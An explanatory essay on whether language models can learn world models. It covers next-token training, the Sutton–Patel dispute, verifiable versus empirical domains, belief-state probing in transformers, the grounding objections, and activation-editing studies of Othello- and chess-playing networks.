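# Can language models learn to predict the world? World models, and the difference between mechanical proof and empirical test

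## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do systems that write software and prove theorems. A world model is an internal model of the states a system can be in and how those states change, which can be used to predict what will happen. People plainly have such models, but researchers disagree about whether a language model can learn one from text, partly because they use "world model" to mean several different things.

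The question matters in practice because laboratories want to use language models for science. Knowing what a new reaction will yield is much more useful than knowing how chemists write about reactions, but a model with either kind of knowledge can give a fluent answer, and the two answers look much the same until somebody checks them. A program can check an answer in seconds in some fields, while other fields require an experiment.

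### How developers train a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection carries a number, its weight. Training means adjusting the weights. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next given all the tokens before it:

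P(token i | token 1, token 2, …, token i − 1)

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might give "be" the highest probability. If the model gives a low probability to the token that actually follows, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable next time. Developers repeat this step across trillions of words of websites, books, articles and code, in a stage called pretraining. The resulting model, called a base model, can plausibly continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

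So developers train the model further by showing it examples of good answers to prompts and adjusting it towards the responses that human raters prefer. More recently they have added a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted towards whatever scored well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program gives the score, for instance by comparing a final answer with the right one or running code against tests. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described RLVR as the major new training stage of 2025. He said that models trained this way develop habits that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

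It is tempting to conclude from the first stage that a language model "only predicts the next token" and therefore cannot know anything about the world. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. It ignores the later training, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a network for a full account of what the finished network does. (The point cuts only one way. It removes an argument against world models in language models, and supplies none in favour.)

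### What a world model is

The idea of a world model is older than AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that in 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head. The organism could use this model to try out several actions and choose the best one before acting. This is how people know, without trying it, that they shouldn't step in front of a moving train.

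Reinforcement learning gives the idea an exact form. A state is the set of facts about a system at one moment that matter for what it does next. A transition model gives the probability of the next state from the present state and an action:

P(next state | state, action)

For a kettle on an old gas stove, the state includes whether the burner is lit and the amount and temperature of the water in the kettle. The actions include turning the knob, lifting the kettle and doing nothing. If turning the knob lights the burner nine times in ten, then P(lit | unlit, turn the knob) = 0.9. With two more rules, that water over a flame gets hotter and that boiling water makes the kettle whistle, one can chain the steps together and predict several minutes ahead. Someone with this model can compare two ways of making tea before trying either.

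The cook never sees most of the state directly. She hears a whistle, sees steam, and infers the temperature. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, therefore distinguishes states from observations, and also distinguishes two kinds of prediction that are easy to confuse. These distinctions separate the claim that a language model "has a world model" into at least three claims.

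It may mean that the model represents states. Millière and Buckner take this to require that some internal activity reliably carries information about the state, and that the network uses this information to produce its output. If a language model is reading a story about the kettle, something inside it should differ depending on whether the water has boiled, and that difference should affect the words it predicts.

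Predicting the world may mean predicting what will be observed, given what has been observed so far. It may instead mean predicting what an action would cause, including an action that nobody in the record took.

Prediction of observations and prediction of the effects of actions can come apart completely. Suppose someone has watched a kitchen for a year, and in that kitchen the cook takes the kettle off the heat within a minute of the whistle on 95 days out of 100. The watcher will correctly predict that a whistling kettle falls silent within a minute, with probability 0.95. Now ask what happens if everybody leaves the kettle alone. It goes on whistling. The watcher's forecast was an average over what the cook tends to do:

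P(next observation | history) = sum over actions of P(action | history) × P(next observation | history, action)

A forecaster can get the left-hand side right without knowing the separate terms on the right. Zhu similarly points out that a video-trained predictor that ignores the action averages over the behaviour in its data, which limits its use for planning. A cook, a chemist or a doctor usually needs the separate terms.

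A system can represent states without being able to make either kind of prediction. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell relays a series of examples from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, shows both. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the sun were five percent heavier. Mitchell placed language models' ability to track who is doing what in a story roughly at the level of the orrery, and knew of little evidence that they have anything like the simulator. Millière and Buckner report that some cognitive scientists are stricter still, reserving the term "world model" for a model that a system can run "offline" to plan and to consider events that never happened.

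### The exchange between Sutton and Patel

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner. His 2025 interview with podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, is probably the clearest statement of the dispute. Patel started from the view that imitating trillions of tokens of internet text requires building a model of the world. Sutton rejected nearly all of this. He said that people have models of the world and that language models only mimic people, so they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

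Sutton reasons that knowledge consists of expectations about what follows what in one's own experience, such as what will happen if one takes a certain action. Experience can show an expectation to be wrong, and the learner then adjusts. He thinks a language model has nothing comparable, because it predicts what it should say next and has no expectation about how the world will respond. Patel objected that one can ask a model what the user is likely to answer. Sutton replied that the model would respond to the question but would not be surprised by a different answer, meaning that nothing in it would change.

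There seem to be two complaints here, that language models make no predictions about the world and that they do not learn from failed predictions once training is over. The second is largely true of current systems, whose weights mostly stay fixed while people talk to them. But it does not establish the first, since a printed tide table also stays the same after a bad forecast and still predicts the tides.

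Sutton's description of the next token as an action also fits a chatbot in conversation better than it fits pretraining. Written records contain what people did and, often, what happened as a result. Zhu points out that where a text gives an action and then its result, a network that learns to predict the words of the result is learning to predict a consequence. These are only the consequences that writers chose to report, and Zhu warns that ordinary pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long periods. Still, predicting the training text sometimes involves predicting what will happen as well as what a person would say.

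Patel then asked why the training that brought language models to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad could not extend to other fields. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because working out the consequences of assumptions is computation, much like planning, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he said that people already know the transition model of a board game, because the rules fix what each move does. The same holds for mathematics in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, where the rules fix what each step of a proof leads to. Elsewhere the transition model has to be learned, and Sutton said that the field had no system that learns one and then plans with it.

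This claim is too strong as stated, and Sutton half expected a counterexample. Zhu's introduction describes one, MuZero, which is a Google DeepMind system that plans by using a learned model to search through the consequences of moves. Javed, who has founded a company with Sutton, narrowed the claim on the spot to models built from abstractions the system discovers itself. Their proposed architecture, OaK, is meant to learn a high-level transition model of this kind from experience. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton acknowledged at MIT that he could not yet show large-scale examples, mainly because reliable continual learning does not exist yet. His alternative therefore remains untried at scale, and does little to strengthen or weaken his criticism of language models.

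Patel returned to the argument in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* and conceded that nobody specifically trains language models to predict how their actions will affect the world. He cared more about whether imitating people gives a model a starting point for learning from ground truth, and he thought it obviously does. Reward can only strengthen what a model sometimes gets right. A network that began with random tokens would never produce an olympiad proof or a working application to reward. A network that has first learned from human writing sometimes does, and training can build on that. He compared AlphaGo, which started from records of human games of Go, with AlphaZero, which started from nothing. AlphaZero was the stronger player, but AlphaGo was already better than any human.

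Patel also thought the dispute over the name was mostly semantic. If we refuse to call a language model's representations a "world model" no matter what they can do, we are defining the term by the process we believe is needed to build one. He is surely right about that. Such a definition would settle the question before anyone ran a test, but Sutton's claim that language models cannot predict what will happen is interesting because a test could prove it wrong.

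Patel's examples, Olympiad problems and software, come from fields where a program can do most of the checking, and Sutton had already set mathematics aside. The examples show that imitation followed by checking works where checks are easy and exact, but not that it works for a question that requires a laboratory experiment. Patel himself noted that a reward for the final outcome carries very little information, perhaps a bit or so for an attempt tens of thousands of tokens long, whereas an animal learns from everything it observes along the way. A little later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) wrote that if AI really were close to learning as humans do, training on verifiable outcomes would be doomed.

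### Verifiable and empirical domains

A checker is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer: a program, a person or an experiment. A mechanical checker is a program that does so by fixed rules. In a verifiable domain, a mechanical checker can judge most answers. In an empirical domain, somebody has to compare the answer with measurements of the world. (The usual word "verifiable" is a little unfortunate, since doctors can and do test medical claims. They just cannot do it by running a program over the claim.)

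Most fields lie between the extremes. Another passage by Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), suggests placing them by asking whether one can start each attempt afresh, make a great many attempts, and have something score each one. Formal mathematics meets these conditions easily, since a proof checker can reject a million failed proofs and check the next one just as easily. Games with fixed rules are similar when the task is to determine legal moves or the final result, but predicting what a particular human opponent will do next is an empirical matter. Code is a little further from mathematics. Tests often run in seconds, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and whether a program that controls a pump works also depends on how the physical pump behaves.

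Chemistry is well towards the empirical end. A program can check whether an equation balances, but a chemist has to measure whether the reaction happens and how much it yields. Each run needs fresh material, and results vary somewhat between runs. Medicine is further towards that end, because nobody can reset a patient, patients differ, and the outcome that matters may be years away. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but would take years to test on a general population.

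Work done beforehand can move a question along this scale by making its answer easier to check. Wei observes that checking the answer to a competition problem is trivial with the answer key. In chemistry or medicine, though, the key consists of past measurements, which don't include the answers to new questions.

Sutton has been interested in checking since at least 2001, when he argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify it. In a talk that The Decoder covered in 2026, he described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping what works, and said that evaluation is the part purely generative systems lack most. Others who doubt language models, including Yann LeCun, see the fault elsewhere. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his call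 for an entirely new approach.

Two questions therefore need evidence. The first is whether a network trained on text learns to represent states, predict observations and predict the effects of actions, or learns only how people write about these things. The second is what a check adds to what the network learns from text, both when the check is a program and when it is an experiment.

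## What predicting text can teach about the world

Pretraining reduces a single number, the loss. This is the average, over all N tokens of the training text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × sum over i of log P(token i | token 1, …, token i − 1)

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. If the network gave the actual next token a probability of 1, the loss is 0. At probability 1/2 it is 1 bit, and at 1/1000 it is about 10 bits, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) goes through the proof that the expected loss is lowest when, and only when, the network's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities of the text.

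The formula for the loss contains only tokens. Facts about the world affect the loss only if they make some tokens more likely than others. That is often enough for a network to predict better by keeping track of something that never appears in its input.

### Why tracking a hidden state lowers the loss

Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s. It is permanently either type A, which prints 0 with probability 0.9, or type B, which prints 0 with probability 0.2. The two types are equally common and look the same from outside. A predictor that ignores what the machine has already printed can do no better than give 0 a probability of 0.55, the average of the two, every time.

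The printed digits contain evidence about the type, though. A 0 is 4.5 times as likely to come from A as from B (0.9 ÷ 0.2), and a 1 is 8 times as likely to come from B (0.8 ÷ 0.1). So if the machine prints 0, 0, 1:

odds of A = 4.5 × 4.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 2.5 to 1, so P(A) ≈ 0.72

P(next digit is 0) = 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.2 ≈ 0.70

On this one digit the gain is small. If the next digit is 0, the loss is 0.51 bits with the forecast of 0.70 and 0.86 bits with 0.55. If it is 1, the better forecast does worse, with a loss of 1.75 bits against 1.15. On average, its loss is 0.88 bits against 0.95. After a long run of digits, however, the type is almost certain. The average loss of the predictor that uses the history then falls to about 0.60 bits per digit, while that of the predictor that ignores it stays at 0.99. Training therefore pushes a network towards keeping something equivalent to the running odds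 of A, even though no one specifies that there are two types.

Riechers and colleagues use sources whose hidden type never changes to explain how language models adapt to a prompt. In one of their examples, the hidden fact is whether a passage is about Harry Potter or Willy Wonka. Ordinary documents have many such facts, some fixed, such as the writer's first language, and some changing, such as who is in the room.

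This argument describes the best possible predictor. A real network may fall short of it or use a shortcut, such as looking only at the last few digits. The argument also covers only differences that affect the text. If some of the machines are red and some blue, and colour has no effect on what they print, a network can't learn about colour from the digits, however many it sees.

### Belief states inside transformers

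Researchers call the running probabilities over hidden states a belief state. In the example, it is the probability of A. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in small transformers, the kind of network that nearly all language models use. They trained the transformers on sequences from artificial processes they chose, so they could calculate the correct belief state after any sequence and compare it with the activity inside the network.

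One process has three hidden states and prints A, B or C. A belief state here is three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues looked for this fractal in a network's internal activity using a probe, a simple model trained to read a fact about the state from that activity. Their probe was a linear regression that predicted the three probabilities from the 64 numbers describing the network's activity at a token. Its predictions reproduced the fractal.

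With 64 numbers to draw on, a regression can find patterns that aren't there. So they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest, where it still worked. When they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, the readings collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also appeared gradually during training and became more accurate as the loss fell, as we would expect from the argument about the loss.

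In the two-machine example the forecast is always 0.2 + 0.7 × P(A), so a probe that finds the forecast has also found the belief state, and its success doesn't show that the network represents anything more than the forecast. The three-state process has the same weakness. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that repeatedly prints two random bits and then a third bit that depends on both. An ideal observer of this process passes through 36 different belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. The distances between the network's internal readings closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). They matched the distances between next-bit forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31). A good predictor needs these extra distinctions because two histories that lead to the same forecast for the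 next bit may lead to different forecasts for later bits.

These were tiny systems, with three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens. Shai and colleagues read the belief states from the network but did not show that the network used them. Later work has addressed some of these limitations.

One difficulty is that when a text depends on several hidden states at once, a table with a probability for every combination soon becomes larger than any network. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five independent hidden processes whose outputs they had merged into single tokens. Tracking every combination would take 242 numbers, while tracking each process separately would take 10. The networks' activity settled into about 10 dimensions. Even when the processes were not fully independent, the networks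 treated them as separate early in training, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested real language models, giving six openly available ones long strings of letters from 40 hidden processes. The team had newly designed 30 of these processes, so the models had to work out each process from the prompt. Probes recovered the belief states with R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The team then made activation edits, which are deliberate changes to a network's internal activity to see whether its output changes accordingly. When they wrote in the activity for a different belief state, the model's predictions generally shifted to match that state. Writing in a random one did not have this effect.

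That is much better evidence that the models use what the probes find. It isn't conclusive because, as Balcells and colleagues acknowledge, the next-letter forecast is part of the belief state and may account for the effect on the output. The models' forecasts were also less impressive than the probe results. For the model the researchers studied most closely, the forecasts were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters.

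In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write 400,000 short English documents while he pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions, which subtly changed its choice of words. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction switched to one of its two neighbours. He then trained a small transformer on the documents alone. A probe could identify the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the writing model worked. But another network, trained on text in which the directions switched at random instead of around the ring, reached 52% on the same documents. So most of the success came from recognising how the direction affected recent word choices, and only a little from learning how the direction changes over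 time.

The evidence that transformers track hidden variables is thin for ordinary text, where researchers haven't built those variables into the data. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found 13 candidate structures in Google's Gemma-2-9B, only a few of which predicted anything beyond what simpler features did, and it describes these findings as preliminary. Transformers clearly can learn to track a hidden state when doing so lowers the loss, but how much of the world they track this way depends on how much of it affects the text.

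### What text leaves out

So far the network has trained on the machine's own output, but most text is somebody's report. Suppose instead that a clerk watches the machine and types up a log, and the network trains on that log.

The clerk finds 0s boring and leaves out half of them. A type A machine prints 90% zeros, but its log shows 82%. A type B machine prints 20%, and its log shows 11%. A network can predict this log as well as anyone could, and tell the two types apart, but still misestimate how often either machine prints a 0. People leave things out in the same way when they write about plane crashes but not about flights that landed safely.

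The clerk also never mentions that the machines hum, because everyone in the factory knows it. A recipe tells the cook to drain the pasta without adding that water runs downwards. A reader can infer some of these unstated facts from the text, since draining pasta only works if water runs downwards. Textbooks and children's books also state many obvious facts. But a fact that doesn't affect what anyone writes has no effect on the loss.

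If the clerk hits the wrong key one time in ten, the two logs have 82% and 26% zeros, so the difference between the types is smaller but still clear. Shared mistakes are worse, because if every clerk trusts a faulty manual and "corrects" the log to agree with it, the network with the lowest loss will reproduce the manual's errors. But where some clerks are more careful than others, a network can predict better by inferring how careful the current clerk is. It may then contain a more accurate picture of the machine than the average log does, and later training can make it answer as a careful clerk would.

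Text may still be useful evidence about the world, but even a perfect predictor of text would get some things wrong and miss others. As with the whistling kettle, a record of what people chose to do may not show what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

### The grounding problem and the octopus

Some critics think that better text would not help. In 1990, Stevan Harnad illustrated the grounding problem with someone who knows no Chinese and has only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. They can look up a word, then the words in its definition, and so on forever, without learning what any of them refers to. Millière and Buckner describe a language model trained only on text as in a similar position, since it learns which symbols go together but seemingly never connects any of them to a thing.

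In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, by which they meant the relation between the words and what people use them to communicate. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns what tends to follow what. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the islander and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks.

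One reply draws on theories that a word refers to something because of its history. I can talk about Aristotle without having met him because my use of the name goes back, through a chain of other speakers, to people who had. Millière and Buckner report that Mandelkern and Linzen extend this to language models, whose words come from the same chains. But on the philosopher Saul Kripke's original account, each speaker must intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Some philosophers don't require this intention.

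Piantadosi and Hill reply instead that much of a word's meaning lies in its connections with other words. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although there is nothing to point at. Text contains plenty of evidence about such connections. Critics doubt that statistical associations between words amount to the inferences that are supposed to give the words their meaning.

I don't think we need to settle this to answer the question of prediction. The octopus story contains both a claim about meaning and a prediction about what the octopus will be unable to do. The prediction has not held up well for language models. The octopus had overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model has read a great deal about bears, sticks and self-defence, and any current chatbot will offer sensible advice. Bender and Koller could fairly answer that the chatbot is passing on what others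 wrote. Failure on problems that nobody had written about would count in their favour, and we can test for that.

A forecast also doesn't have to be grounded in their sense to be right. A network trained on the output of the two types of machine never learns whether the machine is a printer, a loaded die or a nerve cell. But an engineer who reads "0, with probability 0.70" knows which machine to look at and can check whether the forecast was good.

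### LeCun's comparison with a child

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was chief AI scientist at Meta, accepts that language models handle language well. His complaint is that language turned out to be the easy part. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, he points out that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while there are still no fully autonomous cars. Like Sutton, he wants systems that predict the consequences of their actions, and he thinks that coding and mathematics suit language models because their sequences are unusually predictable. (He also has a stake in the answer. As Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports, his new company has raised a reported $1 billion to build world models instead.)

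His best-known argument is a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 sets out. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At about 3 bytes each:

20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 TB

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves deliver about 2 MB a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 TB

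A small child has taken in roughly 100 TB of data through the eyes alone. That is about as much as the text used to train the largest models, which would take a person thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

The arithmetic is correct, but bytes measure storage, so file size is a poor guide to how much a learner can find out. If we save the output of the two-type machine as a text file, each digit takes one byte, or 8 bits. Someone who knows how the machines work is missing only about 0.6 bits of information per digit. A million digits fill a megabyte, but we can learn only one bit from them about what sort of machine it is, which is whether it is type A or type B.

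Vision is also extremely redundant. A child receives the same 7 GB from an hour of staring at a wall as from an hour of watching a kettle boil, and even the kettle looks almost the same from one moment to the next. Redundancy has some value, since children presumably learn that cups have backs by seeing the same cup from many angles, but it means the 115 TB overstates how much there is to learn. Children born blind receive none of this visual data and still come to understand the physical world through touch, hearing and language.

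Text, by contrast, contains the results of other people's measurements. Centuries of increasingly delicate experiments established that objects of different mass fall at the same rate to within about one part in a billion. That result fits in a sentence of a hundred bytes, and no child could learn it by dropping toys. The same is true of nearly everything we know about bacteria, distant stars or the side effects of drugs. I would rather have text than a child's experience for predicting the result of a chemical reaction.

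The calculation doesn't show that text contains too little information, but LeCun may still be right that text contains the wrong information for some purposes. Video of a cup sliding off a table shows how it tips and turns, which people rarely write down. A child can also push the cup and see what happens. These are good reasons to expect language models to be worse at driving and handling objects than at chemistry, but they depend on the content of the data rather than the number of bytes.

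### New physical hypotheses

Even if text teaches a model most of what people have measured, the model might still be unable to come up with a new theory. Tom Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that current language models have this limitation. He is a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems in Lean.

Zahavy borrows a distinction from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and guesses what would explain it. Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but considers them "structurally incapable" of using abduction to reach a new set of physical assumptions.

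Zahavy's example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted the data almost perfectly. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein started instead from the thought that someone falling off a roof would not feel their own weight. He then imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Everything in the box would seem to the physicist to fall just as it does on Earth, and Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration were the same phenomenon. Zahavy thinks this required an imagined bodily experience, and that text cannot supply one. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, so that they can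 do their own thought experiments.

Zahavy concedes that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, and that one could have noticed the conflict between Newton's physics and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. But on his account, Einstein's motive was a conflict of this sort, between Newton's action at a distance and the new field theories. A contradiction between two well-supported theories is a reason to look for a new one, even when they fit the data.

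The definition of abduction is also a problem. Under Peirce's scheme, inferring from 0, 0, 1 that the machine is probably type A is abduction, because it goes from known rules and an observed result to the hidden case. In the belief-state experiments, transformers do something very similar. Zahavy says that the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to find the hidden rule behind a few examples, already test abductive reasoning. He must mean a harder version, in which nobody has yet proposed the right explanation as a candidate. That may well be beyond current models, but then "structurally" is the wrong word, because the claim is about how far they can go.

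I am also not convinced that the jump needed bodily experience. Einstein had never fallen off a roof or stood in a box accelerating through space. He needed to know that all objects fall alike and that people in free fall feel weightless, and both facts can be put into words. He did say that words played little part in his thinking, but one man's recollection of how his ideas came to him doesn't show that they couldn't be reached another way.

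Zahavy offers a historical case but no experiment on a language model. An experiment would be hard to arrange because every current model was trained on text about general relativity, so a model that "discovered" the theory would prove nothing. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel raises a similar problem with claims that language models have produced new science, since nobody can search the training data to check that the finding was new. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, describe the models' capacity for abduction as poorly understood, which seems fair. One could train a model only on text from before 1907 and test what it infers about falling observers, but far less text survives from then, and a failure might only mean that the model was too small.

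I find the part of Zahavy's argument about error persuasive. Two theories that give the same probabilities to everything in the record have exactly the same loss, so pretraining on that record cannot favour the true one, as with the red and blue machines. A model might still propose the better theory, perhaps because it is simpler or removes a contradiction, but the old measurements will not show that it is better. Mercury's orbit gave some support to Einstein's theory of general relativity, but the definitive test, measuring how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight, came years after he published it.

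## Finding states of the world inside a model

A network can lower its loss by tracking a hidden state, but a particular network may not do so. Researchers can check, because they can record and change every number inside it. Much of the early work used board games. The written record of a game lists only the moves, but researchers can use the rules to work out the board after each move and compare it with what they find inside the network.

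### Probes and activation edits

Researchers record a network's activity on many texts. In a transformer, this activity is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers for each token after each layer. They label each list with the true state, such as whether a square is empty, black or white. Then they train a probe to predict these labels from the lists for some of the texts, and test it on the rest. The belief-state experiments used this method. The simplest probe, a linear probe, computes a score for each label by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results.

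A probe can easily read some facts from almost any set of numbers that depends on the text, so a high score may mean little. Researchers usually train the same kind of probe on a network with the same design but random weights for comparison. If that probe does just as well, training the network on text didn't make the fact easier to read.

Even a probe that easily beats this control shows only that the information is present. The temperature of a kitchen wall tells us whether the oven is on, but the oven doesn't depend on the wall. The last step is therefore an activation edit. In its simplest form, researchers add a direction v, taken from the probe, to the activity x:

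edited x = x + α × v

The number α sets the strength of the edit. If the network uses the information, its output should then fit the new state.

### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used this method on Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The list of moves shows directly which squares are full, but working out the colours requires tracking which discs changed on each move.

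The team generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and nothing in the data indicated that the tokens were squares on a board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any game that opened with the move C5 (a quarter of all possible games) had an error rate of 0.02%.

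Linear probes for the board got at least 20% of squares wrong. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at its best, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network got about 26% wrong. Averaged over a game, about 53% of squares are empty. Someone who knew which squares were empty and guessed the colour of every disc would get about half of the other 47% wrong, or 24% of the board, which is close to the untrained network's 26%. So the untrained network probably preserved which moves had occurred and little else, and training added the colours.

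Li and colleagues then adjusted the network's activity until the probe's reading for one disc changed, say from white to black. They had to repeat the edit over several layers, because later layers also draw on activity that still fits the real board. To score the result, they counted the legal moves on the altered board and took the same number of the network's most probable moves. Each illegal move among these counted as an error, as did each legal move missing from them. Scored against the altered board, the predictions had an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

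The edits worked equally well on positions that no legal game can reach, reducing the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the study's most impressive result, because the network can't have seen those positions in training.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Because the linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear representation by changing the probe's labels. Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" got 99.6% of squares right, compared with about 75% for one trained on "black", "white" and "empty".

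To see why the labels matter so much, let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Then, with +1 for black and −1 for white:

colour = m × t

A linear probe can add numbers but can't multiply them, so it can read m but can't work out the colour, even if the network contains both m and t. At best, it can recognise the empty squares and guess the rest, which gives roughly the 75% it achieved. A probe with a hidden layer can approximate the multiplication, which is presumably why the more complex probe worked.

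The right labels also made the edits simple. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that the models learned very similar board features, with accuracies of up to 99% using a method that doesn't need labelled boards.

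### Chess and the strength of the players

The successful Othello edits used a network trained on random games. The same techniques had worked poorly on one trained on about 130,000 human games, so it was unclear whether a network needs artificial data to learn a usable representation of the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset was too small. He trained transformers on 16 million human chess games, written in ordinary notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with each character as a token.

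The larger of his two networks made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, choosing among 13 possibilities for each, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. Karvonen then found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted it from the internal board, leaving the text of the game unchanged. This edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without the edit, the illegal moves were mostly attempts to move the missing piece.

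The edited network also made more moves that were illegal on the real board, some of them into the square that the deleted piece still occupied. We should expect this if the edit worked. But the edit also had unintended effects. In one example, Karvonen deleted a pawn, and the probe's readings for the other pawns became less distinct.

The moves in human games also depend on the players' skill, which can be inferred only indirectly. A probe on the trained network distinguished weak players from strong ones 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Karvonen also edited the network's activity by adding the difference between its average activity in strong players' games and in weak players' games. When games began with 20 random moves, this edit raised the network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to as much as 43.2%. The network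 was trained to predict moves rather than to play well. Random openings look like the work of bad players, so the unedited network probably predicted that bad moves would follow, even though it could play better.

### One board or many local rules

A successful edit shows that changing certain activity inside the model changes the output as a change in the state should. For Othello-GPT, this is good evidence that the predicted moves depend on a representation of the board, though they may also depend on other things. The edit reveals little about how the network computes the board from the moves, because it overwrites the result.

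Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, warn that an edit based on a separately trained probe may not match how the model itself makes predictions. They propose calculating edits from the model's own output instead.

A successful edit also does not show that a network can plan. Millière and Buckner point out that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT tries out sequences of future moves on its internal board. It needs only the present board to predict a legal move.

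They also describe a more serious objection, based on later studies of the same network. Othello-GPT seems to work out the board with a "bag of heuristics", adding together the results of many local rules that sometimes conflict. One such rule might infer the colour of a disc from which neighbouring squares are full. On this account, the network has no single, compact procedure for updating the board, and the accurate probe readings make its method look more orderly than it is.

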